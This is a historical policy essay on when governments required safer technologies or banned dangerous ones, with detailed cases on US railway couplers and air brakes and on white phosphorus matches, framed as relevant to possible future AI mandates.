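# When governments have mandated a safer technology and forbidden the old one, and what it implies for AI

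## What it means to require one technology and forbid another

Governments sometimes decide that a technology is too dangerous to leave to choice, and they may then require a safer one, forbid the old one, or do both. An 1893 law required American railways to fit couplers that worked without a man standing between the wagons. Governments across much of Europe banned white phosphorus from match factories in the decades around 1900, and the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons from most spray cans in 1978. Governments may now face the same choice about work that artificial intelligence might come to do with fewer fatal mistakes than people, such as driving a car or reading a medical scan. If AI is safer, a law could require its use, and could even forbid people from doing the work themselves.

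A *mandate* is a legal duty to use or install a particular technology, or any technology that meets a stated level of performance. A *ban* is a legal prohibition on making, selling or using a technology. The *old technology* is the device, substance or human practice that the law removes. The *substitute* is what should do the same job more safely.

### Two separate acts

Governments rarely require a new technology and forbid the old one at the same time. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to most new cars in the 1975 model year. The National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards* (2006) explains that these cars needed unleaded fuel because lead in petrol spoils a catalyst. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, but it was not fully prohibited until after 1995, some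 twenty years after the converters were introduced.

A government can also require a new technology without forbidding the old one. A rule that covers only new cars, for example, leaves the old ones on the road until their owners scrap them. Congress did the reverse in 1976, when it outlawed polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs, oily liquids that insulated electrical equipment) without naming a replacement.

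If a government requires the safer technology without forbidding the old one, the harm continues for as long as the old equipment lasts. A ban alone stops that harm, but people may replace the old technology with something worse.

### What each instrument leaves to the firm

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish the legal instruments. Suppose that in some country 60 people a year die in fires started by paraffin heaters tipping over, and that one firm makes most of the heaters.

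The most direct kind of mandate is a *design standard*, which requires firms to build in a particular part. A heater, for example, might have to include a switch in which a steel ball rolls off its seat when the heater tilts, shutting off the fuel. The firm can still choose the price and colour but little else, and an inspector can check compliance by opening the casing. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), written about hazardous industries, sorts safety rules by whether they command a means or an end. It finds that rules commanding a means are typically clear and easy to police, but are less directly tied to the harm that prompted them and leave firms little room to adopt a better device. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, goes further, saying that once a government has named the technology, no firm has an economic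 reason to develop a more effective one. The report says that naming the device makes most sense where few options exist, or where officials can easily see whether a device is installed but cannot easily measure what it achieves.

A *performance standard* specifies a result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. For example, it can require a heater's flame to go out within three seconds of the heater tilting past thirty degrees, whether the firm uses a steel ball, a pendulum or an electronic sensor. The firm can look for the cheapest method, but the burden shifts to whoever must check that the method works, and checking can take a lot of work. For car exhausts, American regulators approve a prototype before sale, and manufacturers must then test cars that customers have been driving, at about 10,000 miles, at 50,000, and between 75,000 and 105,000. If a model fails, the regulators can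 order a recall at the maker's expense.

The line between these two instruments is less clear than their names suggest. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), an American court remarked that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring that cars have lights. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, accepts the point but argues that the court lacked imagination, since infrared equipment may one day be cheaper than headlamps. That seems right, and a fair test of any performance standard is whether a firm could meet it with something the drafters had not thought of.

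Under an *outright ban*, nobody may make, sell or use a paraffin heater. The firm may turn to electric heaters or blankets, or it may close. American law on consumer goods treats a ban as a last resort. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the Consumer Product Safety Commission may ban a product only if it finds that the product poses an unreasonable risk of injury and that no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public. Mandatory standards are scarce too, because the commission must usually defer to voluntary standards that industry writes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) counts roughly 40 mandatory rules and bans under that Act since 1972, although the commission oversees about 10,000 types of product.

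The Toxic Substances Control Act once similarly required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people, and a federal court faulted the agency's asbestos ban partly for failing to meet that requirement. According to the law firm Troutman's *In a World Without Congressional*, the court said the EPA had to consider alternatives to a ban and their costs. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016.

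A *prohibitive tax* has almost the same effect as a ban. The heater stays legal, but each $40 heater carries a $200 tax. The firm could pay the tax and keep selling heaters, but in practice it stops. An ordinary pollution tax, by contrast, lets each firm decide how much to pollute and pay for. A prohibitive tax appeals to a legislature that is sure of its power to tax but less sure of its power to forbid. Congress used one against white phosphorus matches in 1912.

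A *phase-out* is a ban that takes effect in steps, with dates and exemptions. A phase-out of paraffin heaters might require shops to stop selling them in two years and households to stop using them in eight, but exempt mountain huts until they have another way to stay warm. This gives firms time to sell their stock and retool. The present chemicals law, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, includes most of these features. A ban or phase-out must begin within five years of the rule, after a "reasonable transition period", and the dates may differ between kinds of business. The EPA can exempt a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative, but only for a limited time. The PCB clauses were stricter. Manufacture had to stop by the start of 1979, and any exemption could last at most one year. To get one, a firm had to show that its product would pose no unreasonable risk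 and that it had made "good faith efforts" to develop a substitute.

A government's boldest option is a *technology-forcing* standard, which sets a level that no product on sale yet meets. Suppose the government rules that in six years no heater may emit more than a tenth of the carbon monoxide that today's best model does. Heater makers must then invent something, license someone else's invention or leave the trade, and they bear the risk that the research fails. The National Academies committee on vehicle emissions defines such a standard as a limit, with a date, that firms can reach only with technology that is not yet in wide commercial use but that experiments or pilot projects have shown to be feasible.

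Officials did not always think they could require technology that was not yet on the market. In the 1950s a Los Angeles County supervisor, Kenneth Hahn, wanted to require pollution controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers told him that any such rule would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until a satisfactory device was on the market. Congress took the opposite view in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which called for a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars when it was not clear how anyone would achieve it. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, said that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The EPA timeline *Milestones* gives the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile by 1975, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile by 1976.

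The Act allowed manufacturers to apply for a suspension of the 1975 limits. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) deals with applications from five of them, including Ford and General Motors, and the deadline was postponed. Even so, about 81 per cent of new cars had an oxidising catalyst in 1975, up from none the year before. European governments required new controls only after they had succeeded in the US market. That was cheaper and safer for Europe, but it works only if some other country is willing to force the technology. The IPCC points out that a regulator can hardly know how much change is possible at a reasonable cost, and so may set the level ruinously high or uselessly low.

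Some rules neither require nor forbid any device. A government could make the heater firm liable for every fire, or require it to study its own risks and write a safety plan. Both rules leave the firm nearly all its freedom. Liability can fail to deter firms because they may not believe an accident will happen to them and because bankruptcy caps what they can lose, as the National Academies study of hazardous industries explains.

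### From the first deaths to a settled rule

Laws of this kind tend to pass through the same stages, though not always in the same order. Someone, perhaps a fire officer who keeps finding the same type of heater at fires, notices a harm. Officials or doctors gather evidence that it isn't due to chance. Engineers develop a substitute, and someone has to judge whether it is ready for every home. Makers and users of the old technology object. If the law passes anyway, the old stock has to be replaced, and researchers can then measure whether fewer people die. Legislators then keep the rule, amend it or repeal it.

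A government can set a target before anyone has a substitute ready, as Congress did in the Clean Air Act. The task of retiring old stock is easy to underrate. By 1980 every new American car had a catalyst or some comparable control, but that doesn't account for the older cars still in use. Legislators sometimes slow the change on purpose. Under the present chemicals law, the EPA must normally exempt replacement parts for complex goods designed before a rule came out, so that a ban on one chemical does not leave a machine with hundreds of components without spare parts.

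The law's effect is also hard to measure. If deaths from heater fires fall by half after it passes, the tilt switch may be the cause, or people may have been moving to central heating.

### How much proof, and of what

The *evidence threshold* is the amount of proof a government had, or needed, before it acted. It applies separately to two claims, that the old technology does harm and that the new one is better. Sixty deaths a year may be enough to prove that the old heater is dangerous without proving that the new one is safer. The new heater might leak carbon monoxide, or seem so safe that people leave it burning all night.

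American chemicals law separates the question of whether a substance is too dangerous from the question of whether a substitute exists. The EPA first decides whether the substance poses an unreasonable risk, and the U.S. Code forbids it to consider costs or any other factor besides risk at that stage. If the EPA finds such a risk, it then chooses between a ban and a milder restriction and sets the dates. Only then must it consider whether a feasible alternative that is better for health or the environment will be available by the time a ban takes effect. If none will be, the EPA may change the remedy, but its finding of unreasonable risk stands.

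A government can act too early or too late. It acts too early if it bans a technology that was not very harmful, or requires a substitute that turns out to be unready or worse. It acts too late if people keep dying from the old technology after the evidence was good enough to justify acting. Waiting for more proof lowers the risk of acting too early but increases the harm from acting too late.

Another invented example shows how the two trade off. The old heaters kill 60 people a year. The new model would probably cut that to 20, but there is a one-in-five chance that its redesigned burner leaks, which would raise the toll to 90. A two-year trial would show whether it does. Ordering the switch at once, instead of waiting for the trial, would save 0.8 × 40 × 2 = 64 lives on average over those two years. But if the burner leaks, 30 more people would die each year until the government noticed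 the mistake and reversed it, which averages 0.2 × 30 = 6 deaths a year. Acting at once would therefore save more lives on average if the government could reverse a mistake in a little under eleven years. If the new heater were as likely to leak as not, the government would have to do so in less than three.

The calculation leaves out money and assumes that every household changes its heater overnight. But it shows that how much proof a government needs depends partly on how quickly it could reverse its decision, which people tend to overlook when they talk about "enough evidence".

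Backing out usually gets harder with time. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easy to change while it is new, but nobody can yet foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, too much depends on it to change it easily. Officials probably also fear acting too early more than acting too late. If a heater that the government required kills someone, there is a scandal and someone to blame, whereas a death from an old heater seems normal. That would push a cautious regulator towards acting late, even when acting early would save more lives.

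### The main cases

Together, the laws below use every instrument described above. Several changed form over time, so the year given is that of the main law or rule, not of full compliance. The 1978 aerosol ban covered only nonessential uses, as the forum essay *What does it take to ban a thing?* also notes.

| Year | Old technology | Substitute | Legal instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | Link-and-pin couplers and hand brakes on US trains | Automatic couplers; brakes worked from the locomotive | Performance standard with a deadline |
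| 1908 | White phosphorus matches in Britain | Matches made with safer phosphorus compounds | Ban |
| 1912 | White phosphorus matches in the US | The same | Prohibitive tax |
| 1970 | Untreated car exhaust in the US | None named; catalytic converters from 1975 | Technology-forcing performance standard |
| 1970s–1995 | Leaded petrol in the US | Unleaded petrol | Phase-out |
| 1976 | PCBs in the US | None named | Ban with one-year exemptions |
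| 1978 | Chlorofluorocarbon propellants in US spray cans | Other propellants and hand pumps | Ban on nonessential uses |
| 1984 and 1991 | Manual seat belts as a US car's only restraint | Automatic belts or air bags, later air bags | Performance standard, then design standard |
| 1989 | Asbestos products in the US | Various other materials | Phase-out, most of which a court struck down in 1991 |
| 2008 | US train drivers with no automatic check on speed or signals | Positive train control, which can stop the train | Performance standard with a deadline |
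| 2024 | Braking by the driver alone in new US cars | Automatic emergency braking | Performance standard |

This report uses these cases because they left good records, such as statutes, hearings, court rulings and death counts, so they are not a random sample. Nearly all are American, and most concern a harm serious enough to reach a national legislature. Rules that officials drafted and dropped, or that failed quietly in a small country, leave far fewer records. The share of successes in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how often such laws succeed.

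## Acting on counted deaths: railway couplers and brakes

Until the 1890s, an iron loop, called a link, and two pins joined most American freight cars. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains that the link fitted into an opening at the end of each car, and a pin dropped through it held it there. A brakeman had to stand between the cars as one rolled towards the other, hold up the loose end of the link and guide it in. The cars closed on his hand if he was a moment late, and could close on him if their bumpers missed each other.

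Edward Laughlin, a 21-year-old brakeman, had coupled thousands of cars before he was injured doing it at Ackley, Iowa, in 1868. The cars were rolling too fast, the bumpers did not line up, and the end of a brake rod went into his stomach. His employer paid his wages for six months and then stopped. *Courting Risk* (Williams-Searle, 1999) reconstructs the case from court papers. Company rules required brakemen to guide the link with a stick, but according to one account from 1890, the average brakeman ignored them, partly because other men would laugh at him.

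Stopping the train was also dangerous, because brakemen had to climb along the roofs of moving cars and turn a handwheel on each one. Some fell off or hit a bridge. Braking killed more men than coupling did, though coupling maimed more. According to Lane's *Lorenzo Coffin and Railroad Safety*, coupling accounted for 43 per cent of railway workers' injuries and 19 per cent of their deaths in Iowa in 1888.

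Inventors had answers to both problems by the early 1870s. Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk, patented a coupler in 1873 that resembles two hands with the fingers hooked together. The halves lock when the cars meet, so nobody has to stand between them. George Westinghouse's air brake let the engineer brake every car at once from the locomotive. As Usselman (1984) describes in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. To stop, the engineer lets air out of the pipe, and the drop in pressure makes a valve on each car send air from the car's own reservoir into its brake cylinder. If the train breaks in two, the pipe empties and both halves stop. In Westinghouse's first version, rising pressure applied the brakes, so a broken train had no brakes.

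By 1889 about 92 per cent of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8 per cent of freight cars did. Cost was one reason. Another was that railways constantly exchanged freight cars, and a new coupler is of little use if the next car doesn't have one. If a tenth of all cars have the new coupler and cars meet at random, only one coupling in a hundred joins two of them, so a railway that buys the equipment gets almost no benefit until the others buy it too. There were also too many designs. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* reports more than 4,000 coupler patents by 1887. That year the Master Car Builders' Association, the society of the railways' equipment managers, adopted the Janney type as its standard, but it could only recommend that railways use it.

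### Counting the injured and testing the brakes

Iowa began collecting railway accident figures in 1878, and coupling caused more than half of the injuries reported in the first few years. In 1882 the state's railroad commissioners wrote that something was evidently wrong, but that they could not suggest a remedy. Their figures were weak because the railways supplied them, nobody had defined a serious accident, and the commissioners calculated injury rates across all employees, including office clerks. They found that 2.9 per cent of workers had been hurt in 1882, while Williams-Searle puts the share at 11.6 per cent of the men actually at risk. His figure may be too high, since he appears to divide all injuries by about a quarter of the workforce, but the commissioners' figure was certainly too low for brakemen.

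One commissioner, a farmer and former army chaplain named Lorenzo Coffin, set out to get a law passed. His memoir, *Safety Appliances on the Railroads* (Coffin 1903), is partisan and written from memory, but nobody else witnessed so much of the story. No national figures existed, so he scaled up Iowa's, at first by miles of track. He switched to the number of locomotives after a railway official pointed out that eastern lines ran far more trains per mile. The total was so large that he was afraid to publish it. When he spoke about it at a conference of state commissioners in Washington in 1888, the other commissioners protested loudly, the Kentuckians most of all. The Kentuckians then went home, asked their own railways for figures and found that Iowa's rate was lower than their state's.

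The newly formed Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, published the first national count soon afterwards. It found that 1,972 railway workers died and 20,028 were injured in the year to June 1889. Among trainmen, the crews who ran the trains, one in 117 died and one in 12 was injured. President Benjamin Harrison likened their danger to that of soldiers in wartime. Congressman Henry Cabot Lodge, who favoured a law, conceded that soldiers' losses were higher.

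The evidence on the substitute for hand brakes came from the railways. In 1886 the Master Car Builders invited inventors to bring fifty-car freight trains to Burlington, Iowa, and show that their brakes could stop them. All of them failed. Air escaped only from the front of the pipe, so the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which ran into them. Coffin, who rode in the trains, recalled shocks that would have wrecked the rear cars and their freight. A second round in 1887 went little better. Westinghouse then set up fifty brakes in his Pittsburgh works and experimented for about three months. He widened the pipe and changed the valve so that air escaped at every car, which carried the signal to brake down the train almost at once. That autumn a fifty-car train came down the hill into Burlington at forty miles an hour and stopped within 500 feet, with nobody on the roofs to work hand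 brakes.

Coffin overheard the chairman of the test committee, an official of the Burlington railway, explain why the companies were paying for the tests. He said they expected public pressure to produce a law, and "we want to know what it will be safe to buy". The prospect of a mandate thus helped produce the evidence later used to support it. By 1890 Congress had a national count of the harm, a brake that had passed a hard public test and a coupler that the industry's own experts had picked. Few of the later cases had evidence this strong before anyone legislated.

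### The Act and its opponents

Railway managers mostly disputed the need for a law, not the evidence. The president of the Pennsylvania Railroad told senators that his company was fitting the equipment as fast as it could, would finish before the proposed deadline, and knew better than Congress what its men needed. Lobbyists put the cost at $25 million to $30 million and warned of bankruptcies. The southern companies were the most hostile. According to Coffin, they said openly that they would spend thousands of dollars to defeat the bill. He also reports a remark, which he could not trace, that black workers were cheaper than couplers and brakes. The bill's supporters repeated it to great effect.

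Not every company opposed a law. The Vanderbilt lines privately encouraged Coffin. Railways that had already bought the equipment had good reason to want a law, because they still had to haul other companies' unequipped cars.

The trainmen's unions, known as brotherhoods, firmly supported the new equipment. *Invention & Technology* calls them passive, but that seems inconsistent with the petition that more than ten thousand brakemen sent to the ICC in 1889. The brotherhoods had begun partly as insurance societies for injured members and their families, so they were paying for the accidents. Injured men and their families could expect little from anyone else. When a brakeman named Stewart died coupling cars for the Illinois Central, his widow sued for $15,000 and settled for $800. By the early 1890s some companies were also refusing to hire men with even slight injuries, so a crushed finger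 could end a career. The brotherhoods backed the equipment even though it would do part of the brakemen's work, whereas later unions fought for laws that fixed the size of train crews.

The Senate passed the bill on 11 February 1893 by 39 votes to 10, according to Voteview's *52nd Congress > Senate > Vote 144*. In the House, opponents stalled all night, and the Speaker then offered a vote that required a two-thirds majority. Southern railway employees had sent telegrams against the bill. George Wise of Virginia, who managed the bill in the House, called the telegrams frauds and held up a pamphlet of resolutions from brotherhoods with more than 100,000 members. The House agreed by 181 to 85, three votes more than the bill needed.

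President Harrison signed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, known as the Safety Appliance Act, on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, every car that a railway used in interstate traffic had to have couplers "coupling automatically by impact" that men could release without going between the cars. Every train also had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using hand brakes. By 1 July 1895, cars needed handholds and a standard height for the drawbars that carried the couplers. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. A railway with enough braked cars could refuse other companies' cars if their brakes would not work with its own, which put pressure on companies that were slow to fit compatible brakes.

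The Act also changed who paid for an injury. Courts had generally held that a man who knew of a danger and kept working had accepted the risk and could not sue. Congress removed that defence where a railway's equipment did not comply with the Act. Employers could still argue that a fellow worker had caused the accident or that the injured man had been careless. Congress did not sharply limit those defences until 1908. Mark Aldrich, an economic historian, estimates that the cost to a railway of a worker's death then rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

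Later accounts disagree about the deadline. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald 1993), a Federal Railroad Administration history, gives it as 1 July 1895, but the statute set that date for handholds and drawbars. *Invention & Technology* credits Congress with extending the deadline, though the Act gave that power to the ICC. The ICC extended it twice, first to January 1900 and then to 1 August 1900. Railways had asked for more time because of the depression of the mid-1890s. The Pennsylvania, which had been expected to finish early, had fitted about half its cars and wanted five more years. The Chicago & Alton also asked for more time, although it had paid an 8 per cent dividend every year since 1888.

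The coupler clause is a performance standard, and it had a gap, as such rules often do. On 5 August 1900, four days after the final deadline, a brakeman named Johnson was coupling a locomotive to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but of different makes that would not lock together, so he had to go between them, and he lost his hand. The lower courts sided with the railway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Co* (1904), holding that automatic couplers must couple automatically with each other. Congress had already amended the law to the same effect in 1903. Voteview's *57th Congress > House > Vote 131* records the House vote as 242 to 4, which suggests that little opposition remained.

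### How much of the fall was due to the Act

McDonald reprints the yearly counts of trainmen killed or injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. Dividing these counts by the number of trainmen gives the rates in the last two columns.

| Year | Trainmen | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per thousand | Injuries per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 181 | 5,539 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
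| 1896 | 162,876 | 157 | 6,457 | 0.96 | 39.6 |
| 1898 | 170,708 | 182 | 5,290 | 1.07 | 31.0 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 180 | 5,055 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 209,043 | 163 | 2,377 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Between 1893 and 1908 the death rate fell by 59 per cent and the injury rate by 77 per cent. Starting from 1893 exaggerates the Act's effect, because the biggest fall in deaths came in 1894, when the Act did not yet require anything and the depression had cut traffic and the workforce. A safer comparison is between the average rates for 1894 to 1899 and those for 1901 to 1908. On that basis, injuries fell from 33.4 to 12.2 per thousand, or by nearly two-thirds, while deaths fell only from 1.04 to 0.83, or by a fifth.

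Railways were also fitting the equipment before they had to. Fewer than a tenth of freight cars had safety couplers in 1888, and 68 per cent did by mid-1898. Some western lines moved early because their trains had to descend mountains and, as Usselman notes, because common owners could convert several railways together. By 1891, 75 to 80 per cent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to notes published by Stanford University.

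Even if the Act accounts for only the last third of the cars, it deserves credit for more than a third of the benefit. If 68 per cent of cars have the new coupler and cars meet at random, both cars have it in only 46 per cent of couplings, so the remaining third of the cars brought more than half of the benefit. The injury figures fit this surprisingly well, since 47 per cent of the fall between 1893 and 1901 had happened by 1898. The close match is partly luck, given the depression, but the timing of the rest of the fall is hard to explain without the law. The injury rate fell by 60 per cent between 1899 and 1901, just as the final deadline passed, and then stayed roughly level for years.

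Changes in reporting probably hide some of the improvement. A law of March 1901 required railways to send the ICC detailed monthly accident reports, so later counts are probably more complete than earlier ones. The trade paper *Railway Age Gazette* gave better reporting as the reason the fall was not even larger.

Britain offers a rough check on what might have happened anyway. British railways did not adopt the automatic coupler, yet their coupling deaths fell too. Aldrich gives these death rates per thousand trainmen:

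| Cause of death | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling, Britain | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Coupling, United States | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking, United States | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All causes, Britain | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| All causes, United States | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

The death rate from coupling fell by 21 per cent in Britain and 55 per cent in America. If the American rate had fallen only as much as the British one, it would have been 1.36 in 1901 instead of 0.78, or about 120 more deaths that year. The averages before and after 1900 imply a smaller saving of about 55 deaths a year, along with some 5,500 injuries. The estimate based on Britain includes deaths prevented by voluntary fitting, so the number the law prevented is probably between the two figures. The effect on injuries was large however it is measured.

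The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence for the Act. In Aldrich's figures, the American death rate from all causes fell by only 14 per cent between 1889 and 1901, while the British rate nearly halved, although he writes that the risks to trainmen had fallen dramatically by 1900. Deaths from causes other than coupling and braking rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 per thousand. Traffic was recovering by 1901, and better brakes allowed railways to run longer and heavier trains, which may have offset some of the safety gain. Coffin credited the law with the whole fall in railwaymen's deaths over its first four years, though by his own account the railways had fitted fewer than half their cars in that time.

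The extensions also meant more injuries and deaths. If injuries and deaths had dropped to their later average in January 1898, when the original deadline fell, about 6,000 fewer trainmen would have been hurt by August 1900 and about 80 fewer would have died. However, the railways may not have been able to convert that fast in a depression.

### Britain after Armagh

British railways had good evidence about brakes by 1875, when a royal commission had eight kinds tested near Newark. *The Newark Brake Trials* describes about seventy runs over six days, with a locomotive and thirteen carriages for each brake. Westinghouse's automatic design clearly won. Government inspectors had been urging companies for years to fit continuous brakes, which work on every carriage, and to adopt block signalling, which keeps a train out of a section of track until the train ahead has left it. Many companies did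 so, but the inspectors could not compel the rest.

On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday-school excursion train stalled on a steep slope outside Armagh, in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom. The crew uncoupled the last ten of its fifteen vehicles so that they could take the front five on first. The train's continuous brakes were not automatic, so uncoupling left the rear carriages held only by a hand brake and some stones under the wheels. The carriages ran back down the hill into the next train, which staff had sent after a fixed interval without knowing whether the line was clear. Eighty people died, many of them children.

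Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act on 30 August, eleven weeks later, though nobody had learned anything new about brakes that summer. It let the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge of railways, order any company to adopt block signalling and to fit its passenger trains with continuous brakes that came on automatically if the train separated. In the United States, Senator Charles Sumner had called for an inquiry into railway deaths in 1871, but Congress took another twenty-two years to act, although coupling alone came to kill more men in a year than died at Armagh. The American victims were workers who died one or two at a time, so the scale of the deaths became clear only with a national count. The British Act's brake rules covered only passenger trains, and the men who coupled goods wagons did not get their own safety law until 1900.

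## Acting on a known cause when a substitute is ready, and when none is

When a railway coupling crushed a brakeman's hand, the cause was obvious. A disease or damage to the atmosphere can take years to appear, so governments must decide how sure of the cause they need to be before they act. That depends on what they would lose by being wrong, which depends on the substitute. Suppose a chemical may be causing $100 million of damage a year. If switching to a substitute costs $5 million a year, a ban pays on average once the chance that the chemical is to blame exceeds 5 per cent. If there is no substitute and going without the chemical costs $80 million a year, the chance must exceed 80 per cent.

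### White phosphorus matches

Manufacturers liked white phosphorus because matches made with it would strike on almost any surface, but its fumes gave workers phosphorus necrosis, or "phossy jaw". The disease usually began like a toothache. The gums swelled and discharged pus, the teeth loosened, and over months or years pieces of dead jawbone came away. *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks* (Ward, 1926) describes a man whose upper jaw became so loose that he pulled out the whole shell himself. About 15 to 20 per cent of patients died.

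Doctors knew that white phosphorus caused the disease long before they understood how. Around 1900 they still disagreed about whether the fumes got in through decayed teeth, and about whether phosphorus itself or an acid it formed did the damage. A government could consider a ban without settling these questions, because every theory started with white phosphorus, but an employer who relied on dental inspections was assuming that the fumes got in through bad teeth.

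By then Europe offered a good comparison between banning the substance and regulating it. Finland banned white phosphorus from its match factories in 1872 and Denmark did so in 1874, and neither had another case in the next 35 years. Sweden chose regulation in 1870, requiring separate rooms for the dangerous work, medical examinations every three months and limits on how long anyone could spend mixing or dipping. Swedish figures reprinted by Ward show that 27 of about 1,100 workers in phosphorus-match factories developed the disease from 1901 to 1905 (24.5 per thousand), and six of about 600 did from 1911 to 1915 (10 per thousand). After forty years of rules, workers were still developing the disease, though at less than half the rate of a decade earlier.

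Regulation also depended on employers reporting their own cases. According to a newspaper report kept by The National Archives in London, officials discovered seventeen cases that the Bryant and May match company had not reported, after a worker there died and an inquest blamed phosphorus. A safer match was already on sale in Britain. According to Fischer, the founder of the Salvation Army had started a factory in 1891 that used red phosphorus, which is not poisonous when pure.

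France moved faster, perhaps because the French state owned the match factories and had to pay for the workers poisoned there. It developed a compound called phosphorus sesquisulphide, which still allowed a match to strike anywhere, and banned white phosphorus in 1897. Countries that exported matches were more reluctant. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they would welcome a ban as soon as other countries adopted one. In 1906 an international conference at Berne addressed this concern with a treaty against making, importing or selling white phosphorus matches, which seven countries signed, including France and Germany. Britain tried strict regulation for about a decade after the French ban, then gave up and passed its own ban in December 1908, which took effect at the start of 1910.

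### Counting cases in America

Many Americans believed they had no such problem. Alice Hamilton, a pioneer of industrial medicine, recalled that doctors had assured her American factories were too clean for the disease, in a passage reprinted in Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017). Then John Andrews, secretary of the American Association for Labor Legislation, showed her his findings.

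The Bureau of Labor (1910) published those findings together with its own. Its agents had visited 15 of the country's 16 match factories, questioned managers and workers, and found 16 cases. Andrews went to workers' homes around three of the factories and found 82. Workers feared losing their jobs if they talked, and those who fell ill tended to leave without saying why. Many of the women had since married and changed their names. Andrews soon had records of more than 100 cases, and Ward later put the total at over 150, four of them fatal. The true number is probably higher, because victims were so hard to find.

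The 15 factories employed 3,591 people, and 65 per cent of them, including 95 per cent of the women, worked where they could breathe the fumes. The cases went back about thirty years, so they cannot be converted into an annual rate, and the total was far smaller than the 20,000 railway workers injured in a single year. But Andrews did not need a large number to show that careful management was not enough to prevent the disease. One modern factory with a good dental programme had produced 40 cases, and 15 of those workers had lost one or both jaws.

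The evidence on the substitute was just as strong. An American company had made thousands of boxes of non-poisonous matches four or five years earlier, and Andrews found that they still struck well on wood and cloth, which refuted a claim that they were unsuited to the American climate. The company's president put the extra cost at less than 5 per cent. A factory superintendent said he missed making a match "that a baby might suck and still not die". The company had stopped making the safe matches because customers knew nothing about the disease and bought the cheaper kind. As with railway couplers, a firm that switched alone was at a disadvantage, but here one law could remove the disadvantage without requiring much new equipment.

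### Why Congress used a tax

Congress could not simply copy the British ban because, as courts then read the Constitution, it could regulate trade between states and with other countries, but only the states could regulate what happened inside a factory. Congress's power to tax was much wider. In 1904 the Supreme Court had upheld a heavy federal tax on coloured margarine and refused to inquire into Congress's motives.

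The U.S. Congress's *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912) set the tax at two cents per hundred matches. The smallest shipping package the Act allowed held 14,400 matches, so the tax on it was $2.88, and no manufacturer would pay that to avoid a 5 per cent rise in costs. Russia had been trying to tax these matches out of existence since 1892 and had to double its rate in 1905, which suggests the original rate was too low.

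Congress was sure of its power over imports and exports, so it banned them outright, imports from the start of 1913 and exports from the start of 1914. The tax on manufacture began in July 1913, almost fifteen months after the Act passed, and manufacturers had until the start of 1915 to sell old stock.

The remaining obstacle was the Diamond Match Company's American patent on sesquisulphide, which meant that a law against white phosphorus could have left every other match maker dependent on Diamond. Diamond had already offered in writing to let rivals use the compound on equal terms if the law prohibited white phosphorus. President William Howard Taft then publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and it did so on 28 January 1911. The Act took another fourteen months, although Appalachian History describes Congress as acting "promptly". Ward calls the company generous. It may have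 been, but the patent was worth little while customers preferred the cheaper white phosphorus match, and Congress was unlikely to outlaw that match if doing so would create a monopoly.

*Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) attributes the end of the disease in match factories to both the tax and the availability of the safe compound. That seems right, since the safe compound had been available for years without replacing the old one.

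### The fireworks that the law left out

The Act covered only matches. Since about 1904 a few American firms had been making fireworks from white phosphorus, under names such as "spit devil" and "son-of-a-gun". They were small discs that jumped and exploded when a child struck them with a heel. When Ward investigated in 1925 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, three factories still made them, and one had started only around 1918. She found 71 people working with phosphorus there and confirmed 14 cases of necrosis among past and present workers. Thirteen were women, and two had died. In most match factories the disease had taken years to appear, but one of these workers had handled phosphorus for only about three months in all.

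The victims' compensation depended on where they lived and whether they could sue. One settled for $16,500, while another accepted $50 to release her employer from all responsibility.

The manufacturers were in the same position the match makers had been in. One wrote to the bureau in April 1925 that it wanted to stop using phosphorus but could not until its competitors did, and asked for a federal prohibition. No safe substitute was ready, though firms were looking for one. The lack of a substitute is a strong objection to a ban only when people need the product. Children can do without one kind of firework, so a ban would have done very little harm even without a substitute.

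Congress could have covered fireworks by restricting phosphorus and listing its permitted uses. A total ban would have gone too far, since Ward found no cases among makers of rat poison, most of whom handled phosphorus only occasionally.

### Ozone and the 1987 treaty

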